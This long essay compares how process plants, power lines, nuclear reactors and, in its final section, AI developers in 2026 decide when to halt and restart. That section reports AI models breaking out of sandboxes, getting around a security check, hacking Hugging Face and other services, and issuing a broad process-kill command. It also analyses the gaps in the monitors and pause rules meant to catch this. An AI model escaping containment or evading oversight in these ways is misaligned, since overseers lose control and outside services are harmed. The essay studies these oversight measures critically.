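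Ice had the same effect at an unnamed chemical plant in Ohio that Marszal describes. Freezing rain froze the handles in place, and the same storm brought down the plant's power lines. The pumps stopped while the heaters kept firing. The safety system still had battery power and commanded the shutdowns, but the shutoff valves did not move. The operators brought the plant to a safe state with the ordinary control valves, and the company then began a project to remove the latches.

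The earlier formula for unchecked upsets would have badly underestimated this risk, because it is accurate only if the trip is no more likely to fail during a demand than at other times. In Ohio, the storm both caused the demand and froze the valves. A second shutoff valve in each line would not have helped if it had the same kind of handle.

Both cases suggest keeping the latch in the logic, where a fault in the reset device is less likely to prevent a valve from closing. The furnace standard requires designers to treat the reset as a safety function, ensure that it doesn't override any other safety function, and prevent permanent resets. According to IBF, the newer edition of ISO 13849-1 adds a clause on reducing people's motivation to defeat safety functions. An operator who has to walk half a mile to lift a handle after each spurious trip has such a motivation, and reducing the number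 of spurious trips would probably help more than making the handle stronger.

Repeated resets are harder to prevent, because the logic accepts each one as valid. An operator who has seen many spurious trips may press reset almost automatically, and press it again when the heater trips a second time. The furnace standard requires a limit on the number of resets within a set period, based on the risk assessment and stated in the instruction handbook. The handbook must also include an instruction to make sure that operation is safe before resetting. Operators can easily ignore such an instruction during a hurried restart, so a limit in the logic would be more reliable than one stated only in the handbook.

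### Resetting from the field or the control room

Someone who has to go to the equipment to reset a trip may notice a leak, a damaged pipe or a colleague still at work, none of which would appear on a control-room screen. A latching handle also needs no programming and works with older safety systems built from relays.

The disadvantage of a reset at the valve is that someone has to approach equipment that has just tripped for an unknown reason. According to Marszal, companies worked hard to move people away from process units after the Texas City explosion, and some control rooms are now half a mile or a mile from the plant. He says the most common arrangement is a separate reset for each valve on the control-room screen. Physical switches in the control room are less common because a plant would need so many of them.

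Pumps are an exception in refineries, where an operator normally starts them at the pump. Marszal attributes this to cost, because a refinery may run for four to seven years between shutdowns, and few companies would pay to automate a pump start that happens once in five years. He warns that engineers from other industries hold different views.

Cameras are a compromise. The furnace standard requires whoever resets the furnace to have a direct or camera view of it and to have the actual process status available. A camera can show that nobody is standing at the burners, but it can't show colorless gas in the firebox or a hairline crack in a tube. For the heater, it seems best to reset from the control room with a camera and good instruments, and to send someone out only when the diagnosis calls for it. Any visit should happen before the purge and relight, while the fuel is still shut off.

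### An electrolyzer vent that has to close again

An electrolyzer uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and a membrane keeps the two gases apart. If a blockage downstream raises the hydrogen pressure too far, hydrogen can push through the membrane into the oxygen and form an explosive mixture. A high-pressure trip opens a vent to release the hydrogen into the open air, where it disperses.

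Marszal uses this as his example of a trip that should reset itself. If the vent stays open, the pressure inside keeps falling until air can flow back in, and the hydrogen side then contains the kind of mixture that the trip was meant to prevent. The vent has to close again before that happens, and the designer can't count on an operator to close it in time. (The transcript of his closing advice has "manual reset" at this point, but his example makes sense only with an automatic one.)

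In this case, a pressure measurement is enough information for the logic to close the vent while the pressure is still above atmospheric, so that gas can only flow outwards. If the pressure climbs again, the vent can reopen. This cycle is harmless as long as the opening and closing limits are set correctly, and a relief valve works in much the same way.

The vent can also close without restarting anything. The designer could make the same trip cut the electric current and latch it off, so that the vent closes automatically but production stays stopped until a person resets the trip. This would satisfy both the exception in clause 11.2.7 and the reason for the rule. Marszal also suggests redefining the safe state. For example, the vent could stay open with nitrogen flowing out through it, which could keep air out for as long as the nitrogen lasted.

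He guesses that cases like this make up one in a hundred, one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, depending on the plant. The range is too wide to support more than the claim that they are rare. His test for finding them is more useful. The designer asks whether the final element can stay in its safe position indefinitely without creating a new hazard.

### Power lines that reclose by themselves

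Overhead power lines are a much more common exception. When lightning strikes a line, the current may jump from the wire across an insulator and keep flowing as an arc. A circuit breaker detects the high current and opens. Without current, the arc goes out and the air around it stops conducting, often in less than a second. The line is undamaged, and the breaker can close again.

Engineers usually estimate that 70% to 90% of faults on overhead lines are temporary like this. The rest are permanent, such as a fallen wire or a broken pole. An automatic recloser can't distinguish between the two, so it recloses the circuit and opens it again if the fault is still there. After a set number of attempts, usually no more than three or four, it locks out and stays open until someone intervenes.

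The limit makes sense because each failed try is evidence of a permanent fault. Suppose 80% of faults are temporary and each try has a 90% chance of success if the fault is temporary. The first try then succeeds in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. Of the 28% that fail, 20% have permanent faults and 8% have temporary faults that haven't cleared, measured as shares of all cases, so the chance of a permanent fault has risen from 20% to 20/28, or 71%. The same calculation gives the later rows.

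| Try | Chance of a permanent fault before the try | Chance that the try succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 72% |
| Second | 71% | 26% |
| Third | 96% | 3% |
| Fourth | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The real decline is probably slower, because later tries often follow longer waits, which give a branch time to burn away or fall off. Still, most of the benefit comes from the first try or two. The same calculation applies to a furnace operator who keeps pressing reset. A second trip straight after the first makes a harmless cause much less likely, so it makes sense to limit resets even when most trips are spurious.

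### When an automatic restart is justified

The choice between an automatic and a manual restart depends on what a person's check would prevent and what would be lost by waiting for it. Let *a* be the chance that an automatic restart fails harmfully, and *m* the chance of the same failure after a person has checked. Let *H* be the harm from a failure and *C* the loss from waiting for the person, including any hazard that grows in the meantime, with both measured in the same unit.

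A manual restart costs C + mH on average. An automatic one costs aH, plus aC because a failed attempt still leaves the plant waiting for someone. The automatic restart is therefore better when

(a − m) × H < (1 − a) × C

Suppose an unchecked restart of the heater causes an explosion once in 500 attempts, a proper check lowers this to once in 5,000, and an explosion costs $50 million. The check is then worth 0.0018 × $50 million = $90,000 per restart, before counting any deaths. If the check delays production by an hour, and that hour costs $20,000, the manual reset is clearly justified. These figures are invented, and the answer could differ for a plant with a much smaller firebox and no people nearby.

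If operators reset without looking, *m* equals *a* and the left side of the formula is zero. The reset then adds delay but no safety, so on this calculation an automatic restart would be better. For a heater, though, the sensible response is to make the check effective again, because an effective check could prevent so much harm.

On the power line, *m* is close to zero when a crew patrols the line before closing the breaker. The first try is then worthwhile if a failed try does less than about 2.6 times as much harm as waiting for the crew. The limit drops to about a third of the harm from waiting for the second try, and to about a twenty-eighth for the third. A failed try usually does little harm, because the breaker opens again in a fraction of a second. The heater lacks this advantage, because its trip can shut the valves again but can't remove the gas already in the firebox.

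The electrolyzer passes the test for a different reason. Waiting becomes more harmful as air approaches the vent, while closing the vent too early does little harm because it can reopen.

An automatic restart therefore needs either a high chance that the cause has gone or an instrument that can confirm it has. The trip has to remain active during the attempt and be able to undo most of the harm if the attempt fails. The number of attempts has to be limited, because each failure makes it less likely that the cause has gone. People also have to be out of danger, because otherwise the possible harm is too large for the other conditions to justify an automatic restart.

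Reclosing doesn't fully meet that last condition, because a recloser can re-energize a fallen wire that someone is about to touch. Utilities accept some of this risk to restore power faster, but they turn reclosing off while crews are working on a line. Many also turn it off in dry, windy weather, when a spark from a failed attempt could start a wildfire. With reclosing off, the line stays dead after its first trip until someone has inspected it.

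## Who may authorize a restart, and on what evidence

Once the purge is complete and the trip signals are clear, the heater's logic will accept a reset, and the operator may have good reason to make one. But whether the heater should run again can depend on facts that no sensor measures and that the operator doesn't know.

### The permissive, the reset and the authorization

Before a restart, the logic must check the permissives, an operator must reset the trip, and the organization must authorize the restart. Each step relies on different evidence, so one can pass when another should fail.

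If every permissive passes but a technician is still tightening a fitting at the burner, the operator should refuse to reset until the technician has left.

Now suppose the technician has gone, the operator has found the broken regulator and had it replaced, and both fuel valves are shut. The plant's records show that one of the valves took 40 seconds to close during the trip, when it should have taken two seconds. The other valve closed on time and stopped the gas, so nothing looked wrong in the control room. Someone who reads the records should withhold authorization until the slow valve works properly, because the heater would otherwise restart with only one reliable valve.

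A manager can also be right to authorize a restart that another gate should block. If the manager approves the restart at noon based on a complete report, and the air damper sticks at two o'clock, the permissive should still block the start. The operator also can't know from the manager's signature whether someone has since walked up to the burner. A bypassed permissive, like the one at Bayer CropScience, allows the start whatever the condition of the equipment, so the person who authorizes a restart also needs a list of active bypasses.

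### The US rule for process plants

In the United States, the main rule is the process safety management standard (29 CFR 1910.119) from OSHA, the workplace safety regulator. It covers processes that hold more than a set quantity of a dangerous chemical, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable gas. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* gives the text as of August 2026.

The employer must have written procedures for each phase of operation and certify every year that they are current and accurate. Startup "following a turnaround" (a planned shutdown for maintenance) "or after an emergency shutdown" is listed as a separate phase from a plant's initial startup.

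The standard requires emergency shutdown procedures to state when a shutdown is necessary and to assign responsibility for it to qualified operators. It has no matching requirement to name who may restart the process or to state what that person must know first.

The pre-startup safety review comes closest to an authorization gate. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer must confirm that:

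- the construction and equipment match the design specifications;
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place;
- a new facility has had a hazard analysis and has resolved its recommendations, or a modified one has met the rules for managing changes;
- everyone involved in operating the process has completed their training.

This review applies only to new facilities and to modifications significant enough to change the process safety information, the plant's written record of its chemicals, technology and equipment. An ordinary trip therefore doesn't trigger it, and neither does replacing the heater's regulator with another that meets the same specification. Raising the limit of the high-pressure trip probably would, because safe operating limits are part of that record. Adding a trip, as LyondellBasell did after its fire, probably would too. It is slightly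 odd that a plant needs a formal review before it starts if it has improved its protection, but not if it has repaired a dangerous fault like for like.

Other parts of the standard fill some of the gap. The employer must correct equipment that is outside acceptable limits before using it again, or take steps to keep the operation safe until the repair. The employer must also begin an investigation within 48 hours of an incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. But the standard doesn't require the employer to finish the investigation before restarting, so a heater could be running again before the investigation begins. The employer also has to judge whether a trip that worked counts as such an incident.

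Chemical Processing reports that sites short of time or money are tempted to rush or skip the review, even where it is compulsory. A company could still do a shorter review after every trip. The first and last items on the list would need only a quick check, and most of the effort could go into finding out what happened.

### Salem, February 1983

American nuclear plants have a more detailed system for reviewing trips, largely because of two events three days apart at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects US reactors, described both events in its *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) and in a later risk analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*.

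A reactor trip at Salem cut the electric power that held the control rods above the core, so the rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. Two circuit breakers stood in series, so the reactor would trip if either one opened. Each breaker had two opening mechanisms. An undervoltage attachment released a latch when it lost voltage, and a shunt coil opened the breaker when it received current. The automatic system used only the undervoltage attachment, but the manual switch used both.

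On 22 February, Unit 1 was starting up, at 20% power, when part of its electrical supply failed. The operators lost some equipment and indicators, and many alarms sounded at once. Water levels were falling fast in the steam generators, the vessels where heat from the reactor boils water. The shift supervisor took 20 to 30 seconds to work out what had happened, then ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back.

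The water level happened to reach the automatic trip limit at almost the same moment. The logic sent a trip signal to both breakers, but neither opened. The manual trip worked about three seconds later.

The event looked like a successful manual trip because the reactor had shut down, so the staff investigated why the operators had needed one. Salem had no formal procedure for reviewing trips. The plant's computer had printed a sequence of events showing that the automatic trip had failed, but nobody read it closely enough to notice. The staff restarted the reactor with two breakers that might not open automatically.

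On 25 February, Unit 1 was starting up again, at 12% power, when the water level fell to the trip limit but the breakers stayed closed. This time the operators had not already decided to trip the reactor, and they tripped it by hand 25 seconds later. The alarms had indicated a trip demand, but the operators neither understood nor trusted them. The operators the NRC interviewed could not say whether one red light meant that the system had sent a trip signal or that a breaker had opened. Their distrust had some basis, since later tests showed that a signal shorter than ten milliseconds could set off the alarm without tripping the reactor.

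The crew took about half an hour to realize that the automatic trip had failed. An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the company to go back to the printout from 22 February and discover the first failure, which no one had noticed until then.

A breaker on Unit 2 had already failed a test in August 1982, and another had failed to open during a real trip on 6 January 1983. The company then cleaned and lubricated the attachments on Unit 1 as well, but the work order classed the job as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department did not review it. Nobody had done preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed. The NRC suspected a combination of dirt, wear, poor lubrication and corrosion from the January work, and considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause.

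The two breakers gave less protection than they seemed to, because the same parts were worn in both and both had received the same maintenance. In its risk analysis, the NRC normally assumed that one breaker would fail in 0.15% of demands, and that the other would also fail in 19% of those cases. Both would therefore fail in about 0.03% of demands, compared with about 0.0002% if their failures had been independent. By 22 February neither figure described the actual breakers. They had worked on 20 February, but they failed on both of the next two demands.

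The analysis put the chance of core damage at 0.0023 for each event, or about one in 430. It assumed that operators would fail to trip the reactor by hand one time in ten, and that other equipment would usually prevent damage even then. The NRC acknowledged that its model did not account for the low power level, so the actual risk may have been smaller. Still, about half of the combined risk came from the second event, which a careful reading of one printout could have prevented.

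### The post-trip review

Salem needed approval from the Commission itself to restart after the second failure. The Commission's staff sorted the problems into those the company had to resolve before restarting and those that could wait.

The breakers received new undervoltage attachments. The manufacturer operated each attachment 25 times before delivery, and the company tested it ten more times after installation. A proposed test program would have allowed more attempts after a failure. A consultant to the NRC objected because even one failure indicated a serious fault in the mechanism. The NRC agreed and required the company to reject any attachment that failed once.

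These tests could catch a badly defective part but not prove high reliability. If each operation is independent, 35 successes in a row rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 8%. Ruling out a rate above 0.15% would take about 2,000 successes. The decision to restart therefore depended more on the explanation of the failure than on the tests. The suspected causes were all linked to age and poor maintenance, so a new attachment would probably work. The company also agreed to a longer bench test of 2,000 operations, half of them with the undervoltage attachment.

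Salem's new review procedure required two qualified supervisors to collect the computer printout, the control-room charts and the alarm records after every trip, and to interview the people involved. If the cause was clear and all equipment had worked as designed, the operations manager could authorize the restart. Otherwise, a station committee had to review an investigation, and the general manager decided whether to restart.

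NRC staff asked why the general manager shouldn't authorize every restart, since he was responsible for the whole plant. The company replied that he or his assistant would always know about the event and could overrule the operations manager. The staff accepted this. They were less confident that the supervisors could interpret the printouts. An instrument specialist therefore had to read each printout before a restart until training improved.

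The specialist probably mattered more than the division of authority. On 22 February, the staff thought they knew the cause and did not know that any breaker had failed. Under the new rules, they would have sent the case to the operations manager as a simple one. A more senior manager would have received the same mistaken account. Someone could find the error only by comparing the record of the automatic signal with the time the breakers opened.

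In July 1983 the NRC extended these lessons to other reactors with Generic Letter 83-28, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events*. An ATWS, or "anticipated transient without scram", is a disturbance in which the reactor fails to trip. The letter covered the classification of safety equipment, testing after maintenance, and the reliability of the trip system. One change was to have the automatic signal also operate the shunt coil in breakers that had one.

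The letter called for post-trip review programs to ensure that the causes of an unscheduled shutdown, and the response of safety equipment, were "fully understood prior to plant restart". Reviewing the equipment's response matters most for Salem, where the staff had studied the cause of the shutdown but missed the failure of the trip. Companies had 120 days to report under oath on their compliance and plans, and could decline an action if they gave a safety reason.

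The NRC's later *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* gives guidelines for a good review, drawn from the best features of the companies' own replies. Before a restart, the review team should have established the sequence of events and the root cause, and the cause should have been corrected. The team should also have checked that the major safety systems responded within their limits, and that the event did not reveal a new concern, such as a fault that occurs much more often than expected.

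The team's leader should be a member of plant management, at least a shift supervisor, who has held a senior operator's licence. The second member should be an engineer trained to analyse upsets. If either disagrees with restarting, the plant stays shut down until an independent committee has reviewed the trip. The committee also takes over if the team can't meet one of the criteria. The company has to preserve the physical evidence, since a later reviewer can't check a part that has been cleaned or thrown away. At Salem, the company lubricated all but one of the failed attachments soon after the second event, and investigators could not make them fail again.

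The committee provides a way to handle trips that nobody can fully explain, such as when an instrument gives one false reading and then passes every test. Under these guidelines, the plant can still restart, but the people who couldn't find the fault can't approve the restart on their own.

### Davis-Besse, 2002 to 2004

The NRC controlled the restart of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio for two years, although the reactor had not tripped. Its owner, FirstEnergy, had shut it down on 16 February 2002 to refuel it (NRC inspection report, 2002). Scheduled inspections then uncovered serious damage to the steel head of the reactor vessel. An NRC letter (2002) describes a large cavity next to one of the nozzles through which the control rods pass. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called the damage the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant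 since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

On 13 March 2002 the NRC listed the actions it expected from FirstEnergy, including getting NRC approval before restarting. In April it set up an oversight panel under a process for plants with serious performance problems (NRC, *EA-03-214*). The panel kept a checklist of the problems to resolve before restart.

NRC's *Oversight of Reactor Facilities in a Shutdown Condition* (2023), the current edition of that process, separates the panel's work from the decision to restart. A typical panel includes regional managers, headquarters staff and the senior resident inspector, who knows the plant from daily work there. The head of the NRC's regional office decides whether to allow the restart, and two senior officials at headquarters have to agree. If the Commission itself ordered the shutdown, it may also need to approve the restart.

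The Davis-Besse restart followed an earlier edition, which had a similar division. On 23 February 2004, the panel presented senior managers with the checklist, the owner's plan for returning to service and the main inspection findings, according to NRC briefing papers (2004). Three days later, the panel's chairman reported in *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Grobe, 2004) that the checklist issues were resolved. He recommended approval, along with a separate order that would place continuing duties on the owner.

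The NRC approved the restart by letter on 8 March (NRC, 2004), but the extra oversight continued. An NRC morning report describes plans for inspectors to watch around the clock as the reactor started and rose to full power, and for further inspections afterwards. This was sensible, because some faults in equipment and teamwork appear only when a plant starts running again.

The NRC's record before the shutdown was much less reassuring. It had let FirstEnergy keep the plant running until 16 February 2002 instead of stopping for an inspection by the end of 2001. According to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*, the NRC's own inspector general found "strong justification" for ordering an earlier shutdown. The company had warned that stopping early could be costly and cause power shortages. ENR reported that the inspector general attributed the roughly six-week delay largely to concern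 for the company's finances.

The commissioners rejected this finding in a reply to the inspector general, calling the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" and defending the staff's actions as prudent (NRC, 2003). The dispute over motives is hard to settle from outside. But the GAO also found that weaknesses in NRC programs had contributed to the incident, and that some persisted even though both agencies had identified them earlier.

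The NRC was therefore strict about the restart but had been lenient about the shutdown, perhaps partly because the default had changed. Before Davis-Besse shut down in February 2002, the NRC had to make a case for stopping it, whereas afterwards FirstEnergy had to make a case for starting it. A latch also makes the safe state the default, because the equipment stays tripped until someone resets it.

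### An authorizer with no stake in production

The main argument for an independent authorizer is that a company pays the full cost of delay but often only part of the cost of an accident. NRC's *Issue 59*, a 1980s analysis, assumed that a day of downtime cost a nuclear plant $300,000. Suppose one more day of checks would avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion accident. The checks are worth $1 million to society, so the plant should wait. But if the company would bear only $200 million of the damage, the checks are worth just $200,000 to it, and it would do better to restart.

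Apart from money, people who ran the plant during a trip may be biased because they are reviewing their own decisions. At Salem, the operators had shut the reactor down safely on 22 February, and the staff had little reason to look for a failure that had done no harm. Seniority doesn't solve this problem, because a general manager has more authority than an operations manager but is at least as responsible for production.

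One objection is that an outsider knows less about the plant. A regulator may not recognize an odd sound from a pump or know which gauge usually reads high. The NRC's failure to prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse supports this objection. Salem is a partial counterexample, because the company's staff knew the plant and had the printout but discovered the failure only after NRC inspectors asked questions. An outsider can notice that a report lacks evidence without being able to diagnose every fault. Including a resident inspector on the panel also helps, though an inspector who works beside the same people for years may come to share their assumptions.

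Critics also worry that the authorizer will approve restarts out of habit, since it is easy to stop reading reports carefully when 99 of 100 are sound. Salem's division between simple and complex cases reserves senior people's attention for the complex ones, but it fails if someone wrongly classes a case as simple. A better safeguard is to have reviewers record specific facts, such as the time of the trip signal and the time each breaker opened, so that someone else can check a sample of past approvals against the original records. A low refusal rate doesn't prove that the authorizer is careless, since most restarts may deserve approval.

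Delay is the most serious objection, because every plant with an outside authorizer will experience some. At $300,000 a day, the two years at Davis-Besse would have cost about $225 million, although the plant couldn't have run safely for much of that time anyway. Documentation also takes work. Patricia Norry, the NRC's director of administration, estimated that the actions in Generic Letter 83-28 would take companies 50,233 hours of paperwork a year. That is about 500 hours per reactor, assuming roughly 100 reactors. Waiting can also be dangerous, as it was for the idle column at First Chemical.

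An outside review need not take years. The Vogtle plant in Georgia lost vital electrical power on 20 March 1990, and its owner presented its findings to the NRC 20 days later. The NRC's *Completion of Confirmation of Action Letter Commitments* records that the regional administrator agreed the plant could safely return to operation. A review can take longer when the owner still has much to find out, which the NRC's 2023 guidance treats as a reason for choosing closer oversight.

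Sending every trip to a regulator would probably waste effort and encourage superficial approvals. A plant could reasonably let an internal reviewer with no production duties approve the restart after a trip whose cause is known, if the records show that the protection worked. An outside authorizer seems worth the delay when the trip failed, when nobody can find the cause, or when the same fault keeps returning. These cases support such a division, but estimating how many accidents it would prevent would require comparing many restarts with and without independent approval.

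### When stopping is worth the cost

A trip has a cost even if the restart goes perfectly, and the restart adds a risk of its own. Let *p* be the probability that harm will follow if the process keeps running, and *L* the loss that the trip would avert. Let *R* be the expected harm from the restart and *D* the cost of the downtime. With everything in the same unit, a trip is worthwhile when

p > (R + D) / L

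If the restart risk and the downtime each count as a loss of 5, and the loss averted is 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,000, or 1%. Among trips made right at that threshold, 99 in 100 will be spurious. A plant manager who sees only the 99 needless restarts may want to raise the trip limit, but the loss averted by the other trip is large enough to offset all of them.

If better procedures cut the restart risk from 5 to 1, the threshold falls to 6/1,000, or 0.6%, so safer restarts justify earlier trips. Suppose the lower threshold increases the number of trips from 10 a year to 20. The total restart risk still falls from 50 to 20, while the cost of downtime rises from 50 to 100. Each additional trip costs 6 and averts an expected loss of between 6 and 10, so the extra downtime is worthwhile. Without safer restarts, each additional trip would have cost 10, more than it averted.

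The NRC accepted some needless trips at Salem after 1983. It told the company to have its operators trip the reactor by hand as soon as the indicators showed an automatic demand, without first evaluating the condition of the whole plant. Some of these trips would come after the need had passed, but the NRC expected such trips to be about as rare as failures of the trip system and considered that acceptable.

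Sometimes shutting down is risky enough to change the decision. Nuclear plants have to shut down, often quickly, when certain safety equipment breaks, but the shutdown may create a need for that equipment. In *Issue 59*, the NRC examined a reactor whose two backup systems for injecting water had both failed. The main danger was also losing the normal water supply, which could happen during the shutdown or while the plant kept running.

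| Decision | Estimated core-melt frequency per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 3.5 |
| Run for 1 day | 2.2 |
| Run for 1.5 days | 3.2 |
| Run for 2 days | 4.3 |

On these figures, it is safer to keep running if a repair will take less than about a day and a half. (The NRC divided the frequencies by 30 because it thought its source data overstated the danger, but this doesn't affect the comparison.) The NRC pointed out that the result is fragile. It had little data on how often a shutdown interrupts the water supply, and it rounded one estimate up from about 0.006 to 0.01. Without that rounding, the break-even time falls to about 22 hours, so shutting down becomes slightly safer than running for a full day. But the comparison also leaves out the risk of the later restart, which would favor staying in operation.

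The formula also shows how the authorization process can affect the decision to trip. If a review cuts the restart risk from 5 to 1 but adds 2 to the cost of downtime, the combined cost falls from 10 to 8 and the threshold from 1% to 0.8%. If the same review is slower and adds 6 instead, the combined cost rises to 12 and the threshold to 1.2%. People who expect such a slow review after every trip then have a reason to tolerate more danger before they stop the plant.

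## AI systems halted and restarted in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI developers, halted work on their most advanced models several times in 2026 and restarted most of it within days or weeks. Each time, the company decided when to stop, what had to change and when to resume. Nearly all of these halts were human decisions rather than automatic trips. The main evidence of what happened is the companies' own accounts.

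Developers train a large model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text and other data. During reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference means running the model to get answers or actions, in a product or in the company's own research. Many models can also use tools to run code, browse websites or operate other programs.

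A model is physically easier to stop than a heater. The computers go idle, no heat or gas builds up, and training can later resume from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters. But the checkpoint preserves whatever tendencies led to the halt. If nobody changes the model or its surroundings, the restarted model may well do the same thing again.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

The first of these halts involved an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. The company gave staff limited, monitored access to it. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

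OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes two cases. In one, a model told to post its results only to an internal messaging system spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it away from outside systems, and then published the results on a public website. In the other, it worked around a security check while trying to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused access.

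OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also trained the model to keep following its instructions through long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. A new monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look harmless on its own. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Of the measures OpenAI described in 2026, this one most resembles a trip with a manual reset, although the user who resets it is also waiting for the results.

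Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

Replaying known failures is a sensible test, but it mainly shows whether the safeguards catch problems similar to those already noticed. OpenAI did not report what share of the replayed failures the safeguards caught. It acknowledged that a replay may not reproduce the original action, partly because of chance, so an uneventful replay is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

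The severity ratings also call for caution. One of the missed actions was a command to end every process that the model had permission to end on one part of the system. It did no harm because it timed out. The command's limited reach may justify the low rating, but the timeout doesn't, because a timeout isn't a safeguard. OpenAI's account mentions no outside check of the ratings or of the decision to restore access.

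### After the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July, the day after publishing that account, OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The date comes from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models had broken out of a controlled test environment and also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

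OpenAI responded with several overlapping halts, which it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the incident, it paused inference with its most capable models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then examined each training run, evaluation or other computing job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, and others needed further changes.

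The new controls required stronger sandboxes and more separation from the internet. OpenAI designed them so that compromising one workload or supporting service would not be enough to give a model unauthorized access to the internet or to other internal networks. As with the heater's two shutoff valves, this works only if the barriers don't share a weakness.

Clearing the workloads one by one let OpenAI hold back the risky ones without stopping everything, but it also required many separate judgments. The August post does not identify who made them or describe how anyone checked them.

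OpenAI also had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing the risks of more capable models, these include the ability to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so the company was responding to a measured capability rather than to anything Astra had done.

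Some Astra training and evaluation met the stricter requirements and continued. By 18 August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first (alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend and respond to human oversight). This order makes sense because the company needed the results of that work to judge whether the rest could resume.

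OpenAI stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It used the time to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to extend its monitoring. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

The largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. OpenAI wanted to use smaller runs to assess the models' behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Testing at a smaller scale first limits the damage if something goes wrong, but some behavior may appear only in larger or longer runs. The August post did not specify how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met its own condition when it restarted the run ten days later.

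### The 30-minute rule

Before the attack, OpenAI mainly monitored models in internal use and its most advanced RL runs, not every training or inference run that used tools. In the August post, OpenAI extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol, and to all tool use by Astra.

In the new system, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

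This rule places the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the model running. If the evidence is still ambiguous after half an hour, the staff should stop the run even though nobody has proved that anything is wrong. Without the rule, they could investigate for hours while the model kept running.

Even so, the rule gives weaker protection than a trip, because a person has to stop the run and the model can continue during the investigation. OpenAI also aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something of concern. If the alert and the investigation each took the full 30 minutes, the model could keep working for an hour. The long-horizon model needed about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. Monitoring might catch such an attempt early, but if it catches only the escape itself, an hour's delay could be too long.

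The rule is also about stopping, and the post does not say who may resume a run that staff have paused or what they would have to show first.

Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the inference it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. A developer in a hurry would save time and money by monitoring fewer runs, much as a plant gains production by skipping a purge.

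On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for RL training that come closer to an actual trip. They recommend a system that alerts an on-call person and automatically pauses the affected run before it causes harm, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of what agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) do. Investigators need such records for the same reason the NRC wanted nuclear plants to preserve physical evidence after a trip. The guidelines cover only RL training, not models in internal or public use.

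### Eleven days in September

OpenAI published those guidelines during another pause. By then, it had removed live internet access from frontier training and given its models an "offline world" of saved web pages to practise on. On 20 September, a model in training found a way out of this environment and, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped RL training, evaluation and internal inference with its frontier models, and resumed on 1 October.

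Some news reports give a different date for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September. But OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives 20 September for both the incident and the pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, whereas a pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days. The "2" in the syndicated report is probably a typo for "20".

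In September, about a month after OpenAI described its new rules for isolating workloads, a model got out again. This is evidence about how well the August restarts went, because the review had left at least one way out. The incident was much smaller this time, and OpenAI said it had been contained, so detection and response may have improved even though the isolation failed. The sources do not say whether the model belonged to one of the runs that OpenAI had halted and cleared during the summer.

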